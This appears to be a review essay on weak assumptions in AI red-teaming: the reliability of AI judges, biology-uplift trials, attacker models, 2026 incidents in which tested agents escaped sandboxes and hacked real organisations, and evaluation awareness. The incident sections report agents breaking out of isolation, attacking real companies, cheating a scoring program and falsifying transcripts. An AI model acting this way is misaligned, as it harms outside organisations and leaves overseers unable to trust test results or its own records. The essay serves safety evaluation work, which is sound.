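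Wargame designers have faced the same difficulty for two centuries, because they cannot know for certain what a cavalry charge would have achieved. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applied the designers' adjudication methods to AI judges, using 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. For each action, the adjudicator sets the number that a 20-sided die has to reach. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the adjudicator, so any change in the outcome had to come from the ruling.

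Under the "rigid" method, a rulebook sets the number. Under the "semi-rigid" method, an AI judge starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it, and under the "free" method the judge sets the number alone. When Epstein reran the same judge on the same actions, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 per cent under the free one. Switching to another company's model changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same judge, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The judge's instructions may therefore deserve more of an evaluator's time than the choice of judge.

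A panel of four AI judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. In a red-team exercise, two judges could likewise report almost the same success rate while disagreeing about which attacks worked. Engineers would then fix different weaknesses depending on which judge they relied on.

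Epstein also counted how many rulings each of the exercise's published findings depended on. One finding depended on 190 rulings and held up in every game under every adjudicator's first run. Another depended on 15 and changed every time Epstein reran a judge. This count is easy to make from existing records, and it would be useful in red-team reports because their most alarming claim is often about a handful of successes. Asking the judges how sure they were was less useful, since none of the panel's 1,511 rulings was marked "not sure". Disagreement within the panel didn't predict which rulings were fragile either.

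The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein was re-judging an exercise from his own organisation. It measures how much rulings change but can't show which are correct. He also accepts that nobody has yet shown that judges of AI responses behave like judges of game moves. A judge that changed 3 per cent of its rulings on 1,000 attacks would change 30, more than the 20 successes in a test with a 2 per cent success rate. But most refusals are probably easier to judge than a diplomatic manoeuvre, so the real number may be much lower.

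### Whether laboratory skill limits the misuse of biology

Many assessments of whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon assume that practical skill is the obstacle. On this view, a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If the assumption holds, a company can worry less about releasing a model that answers difficult biology questions, but if it doesn't, the model needs strong safeguards.

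In 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published an early red-team study in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Experts who rated the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The models dated from 2023, and the exercise ended with a written plan, so it didn't test whether a team could have carried out its plan.

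In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, argued that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge. They pointed to people who had managed difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives for his 2011 attack. They also reported that three leading models could accurately describe the steps of a demanding virology procedure. These are good reasons to doubt that tacit knowledge is always necessary, but the cases they chose are all successes, and there is no count of the people who tried and gave up. An accurate description also doesn't show that a novice could follow it.

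Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory, without a teacher, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

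Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain this difference, but with so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. If the models had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than half the time.

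Participants with the models did slightly better on other measures. They scored higher on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. This analysis is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but a modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit.

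The low completion rates in both groups of the trial support the claim that practical work is hard for novices, although nine people finished without any teaching. It is a separate claim that AI removes this difficulty, and mid-2025 models mostly didn't. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. A red team would have learned very little from volunteers' opinions alone.

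Hong and colleagues varied one assumption, access to language models, and kept the rest of the threat model fixed.

| Assumption | Value in the trial | What a plausible change might do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill | Little experience, mostly undergraduates | Unknown, since an expert may need less help but can make better use of it |
| Help from others | None, with messaging blocked | A team would probably succeed more often, with or without AI |
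| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | More people would finish, and the gap between the groups could grow or shrink |
| Laboratory and materials | A fully equipped laboratory with a stock list | Success would be rarer if attackers had to find their own |
| Training in the use of AI | Four hours for everybody | Better users might get more accurate answers |
| The models | Mid-2025, with safety classifiers off | Newer models might help more, and active safeguards might block the help |

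The researchers checked whether prior experience changed the effect of AI on one task and found no sign that it did, but all the participants were close to beginners. The last row is the most likely to be out of date, because AI companies release new models every few months and a trial like this takes most of a year to run and write up. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether the result still holds. Using trained biologists as participants would test a different kind of attacker, whom Brent and McKelvey also worry about.

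### Realistic and speculative attackers

Hong and colleagues at least specified their attacker in detail, which critics of AI red teaming say many testers fail to do. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should adopt the habits of computer-security red teams, which first study who might attack a system and then imitate those attackers. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage or a search for weaknesses in the surrounding software, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component.

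The omission matters because an attacker takes the easiest route, which may not involve the model. A company could spend months reducing the success rate of attacks on its chatbot while leaving its database of customer conversations open to anyone with a stolen password. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by questioning whether it needs AI and who might turn it against its users.

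In-house testers may also share the company's idea of what harm looks like. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises meant to correct this, including one in 2024 that enrolled 457 adults living in the United States. Volunteers from outside the company can suggest goals that its staff would not have listed. But they aren't a sample of real attackers either, particularly when the task is to make a film guide reveal the ending, as in one of the 2024 exercise's three scenarios.

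The argument for speculative threat models is that realistic ones rely on past attacks, and a new technology has few. Sinha and colleagues discuss threats that ordinary security doesn't face, such as a misaligned AI system, where the software is the adversary. In September 2025 they judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk, or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios. Ten months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A red team that considered only attackers with a track record would have had no reason to prepare for that.

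Speculation is also easier to justify when a mistake is hard to reverse. A company can add a filter to a chatbot if a new kind of attacker appears, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. It should therefore test that model against attackers who don't exist yet, including ones with better tools and more computing power than anyone has now. Testers' time is better spent on attacks that are already happening when the company can update a chatbot every day.

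When testers combine unskilled and highly skilled attackers in one success rate, the result depends on a guess about how many tries come from each group. Suppose unskilled attackers succeed on 1 per cent of tries and highly skilled ones on 40 per cent. The overall rate is about 1.4 per cent if one try in 100 comes from a skilled attacker, and 4.9 per cent if one in ten does. Nobody knows the right proportion while the attackers are still hypothetical. Testers can avoid the guess by reporting the two rates separately, with a description of each kind of attacker, so that the company can see the risk it would accept by releasing the model.

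## Assumptions about the test environment and the model's behaviour under test

Even with a realistic attacker and an accurate judge, a red team testing an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to act on its own) also assumes that nothing the agent does can reach the outside world and that the agent behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. The first assumption failed in tests of several companies' models in 2026, and some of those failures are also relevant to the second.

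### Why testers depend on isolation

Testers who want to know what a model could do for a criminal often switch off the safeguards that protect the public version. They then put the model in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to have no route to outside systems. In a typical task, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), running such tests without the usual safeguards is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained. Isolation therefore matters to the decision whether to run the test at all.

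It also affects the score, because a model that gets online may look for the answer instead of working it out.

### A connection that nobody tried

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests with its contractor Irregular. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Stating the assumption in the prompt made the problem worse, since it gave the model a reason to treat any real company it found as part of the exercise.

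Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day had identified six runs that reached real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, so the failure had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

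Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Trying to open a website from the test machine would probably have revealed the fault within a minute.

Anthropic says measures such as checking all internet routes, monitoring tests live and reading the logs more closely could have prevented the incidents. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and promises continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility, because when two companies share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the network. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

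### One contractor, several companies

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. In one scenario, its engineers invented a company whose name turned out to match a real website. They usually check for such matches, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that they missed this little-known site. In a handful of runs, models attacked it. A name check can also go out of date, as the RAND simulation's night-flying figure did, because somebody may register the name afterwards.

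Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, which leaves little time to question the set-up. It now plans to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers and to recheck every scenario before each run. It is also creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one on 29 July. In early August, Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved in its case. Irregular told The Record that the three companies had the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google's case dated from May, and Irregular says it told all the affected companies in late July, so the failure apparently lasted two to three months. If Hugging Face had not reported a break-in, these tests might have continued with the connection open.

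Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The company said it hadn't needed to announce it because its Gemini model had stopped itself each time and its safety checks had worked. Even if the model behaved well, the isolation had failed, and other testers could have learned from that. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the company worked with the contractor on changes to its testing.

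The full extent of the failure is unclear. Irregular traces it to a single scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular never said how many incidents occurred in total. But four companies with separate safety teams relied on the same contractor's network, so their tests shared a premise, as the British influenza exercises did.

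### A sandbox that had passed its tests

OpenAI's case is harder to prevent because the company had tested the sandbox. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes runs on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. However, they could reach a shared service for installing software that had internet access, and they exploited previously unknown flaws to get through it.

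Staff noticed parts of the problem long before they understood it. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a test run | Staff traced the activity but advised that the run could continue |
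| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service and it failed | Engineers rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got online again | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI connected the two events and stopped the tests |

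The final escape lasted 12 days, but about eight weeks had passed since agents first got online. The June alert is the most troubling entry because its investigators correctly identified the test and the message board but had no rule requiring the run to stop when agents left the sandbox. OpenAI has since promised such rules, including who may halt a run and who may restart it. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

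OpenAI has also added separate barriers around the sandbox and the wider network, and regularly uses its own models to attack them. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools. Its earlier monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

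Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They expected the program to check their method and disqualify them, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

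Cheating could therefore also have inflated scores. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. A model that honestly solved 449 tasks and cheated on those 198 would raise its score from 50 to 72 per cent. Those 198 also made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so designers should also examine the assumption that every task has a solution.

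The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Anyone who relies on transcripts to check a sandbox assumes that the agents can't alter them. METR's analysis is also limited because it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions.

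### Internet access by design

AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The test started on 25 July, and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later (OpenAI, 2026). AISI contained the activity within about an hour. By then, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but adds that they came from a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 independent cases.

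AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. It had assumed that the limits on targets implied limits on internet use. OpenAI has promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

| Test | What the testers assumed | Could a check before the run have found the problem? |
|---|---|---|
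| Anthropic and Google, with Irregular | The machines had no internet access | Yes, by trying to open a website |
| OpenAI, in its own sandbox | The agents couldn't get past the barriers | Only by attacking the sandbox as skilfully as the agents did |
| AISI | The agents would use the internet only to get tools | Not by testing the connection, though a reviewer could have noticed the missing instruction |

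Most of what anyone knows about these failures comes from the companies involved. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Evaluation awareness

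A model has evaluation awareness if it detects that it is being tested. This awareness makes the test result misleading only if it changes how the model behaves, as a driver might slow down after spotting a police car.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and counting how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. They also altered models' reasoning and found that models secretly broke rules less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test. The second finding is more worrying because it links awareness to behaviour.

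These percentages measure how often a model says it is being tested, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a model recognises 40 per cent of tests and mentions half of those, for a measured rate of 20 per cent. If further training leads it to mention only a quarter of the tests it recognises, the measured rate falls to 10 per cent, even though the model still recognises 40 per cent of tests.

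Apollo ran into the problem again in early 2026, when it tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo thought the result was little evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

In the incidents with Irregular, models made the opposite mistake and took reality for a test. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued itself out of the correct conclusion, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same point. Anthropic warns against reading much into this apparent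 improvement, since the three models faced different scenarios.

Testers usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Mythos 5 suggests that a model could also do harm in real use because it thinks it is being tested and that harm in a test doesn't count. Good behaviour in tests that the model mistakes for real use would not rule this out.

### Comparing a test with ordinary use

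After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. In this case, the model behaved worse in the test than in conditions closer to ordinary use.

The figure doesn't measure evaluation awareness, because the model attempted the same hacking tasks in both conditions and may have recognised both as tests. OpenAI describes the instructions and the software as changing together, so the figure also can't show how much each contributed, though a factorial design could. The relevant rate depends on the decision. A company releasing ChatGPT would care about the lower rate, but a company letting its own researchers use the bare model should plan for the higher one.

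### Varying how realistic a test looks

Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by running one task in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. The artificial version might have an invented company with three employees and a conveniently placed password file, while the realistic one has years of routine emails and half-finished documents. Researchers can also tell the model that the situation is real, or edit its reasoning as OpenAI and Apollo did. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some cases.

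Each method of changing a model's awareness that it is being tested can also change other things that affect its behaviour. Adding years of emails makes the task longer, so the model may never read far enough to find an opportunity to misbehave. Suppressing internal activity linked to awareness may disturb the model in other ways. The temptation, the task and the tools should therefore stay the same in both versions of the test, and a finding is stronger if several methods produce it.

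The two versions can produce the same rate of misbehaviour even if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the invented figures below, the second and third models misbehave 10 per cent of the time when they take a situation to be real and never when they recognise a test. Both take ordinary use to be real.

| Model | Recognises the artificial test | Recognises the realistic test | Misbehaves in the artificial test | Misbehaves in the realistic test | Misbehaves in use |
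|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same everywhere | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sees through both versions | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Is fooled by the realistic version | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% | 10% |

The first two models have identical test results, but one is ten times as likely to misbehave in use. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether the model still recognised the realistic version as a test. If recognition fell from 90 to 20 per cent and behaviour didn't change, the null result would be reassuring. But researchers would have to measure recognition from the model's remarks or its internal activity, and neither is fully reliable. Asking the model during the task might reveal that it is being tested.

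A small experiment can also miss a real difference. If realism doubled the rate of misbehaviour from 1 to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version of the test for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. With 200 runs of each, they would expect two cases in one version and four in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What testers can check and what they have to infer

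Realism and isolation can conflict. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and AISI allowed access for the same reason. But an agent can harm any real service it can reach. Testers could instead provide a recorded copy of selected websites, though the model might infer from a missing page that it was in a test. They may do better to run two tests, a sealed one to measure dangerous skills and a more open one, with the usual safeguards on, to study behaviour.

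Before a run, a technician who knows nothing about the model can check within minutes whether the network is open, whether an invented name belongs to a real company, and whether the prompt states the limits. The technician can't check in the same way whether a particular model can break through a closed barrier, because that depends on the skill the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's sandbox had passed its checks, but the agents then found flaws that the checks had missed. Testers therefore have to partly infer that a highly capable model is isolated, and they need monitoring and an automatic way to stop the run in case they are wrong.

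Until a model is released, testers can only infer how it will behave in ordinary use. If it never misbehaves in 10,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300 cases in a million tasks, and the limit applies only if the model behaves the same way in those tasks as it did in the tests. After the release, the company can look for misbehaviour directly, but by then customers are exposed to it. Releasing the model to a small group first would let the company compare the rates in testing and in use while fewer people were at risk.
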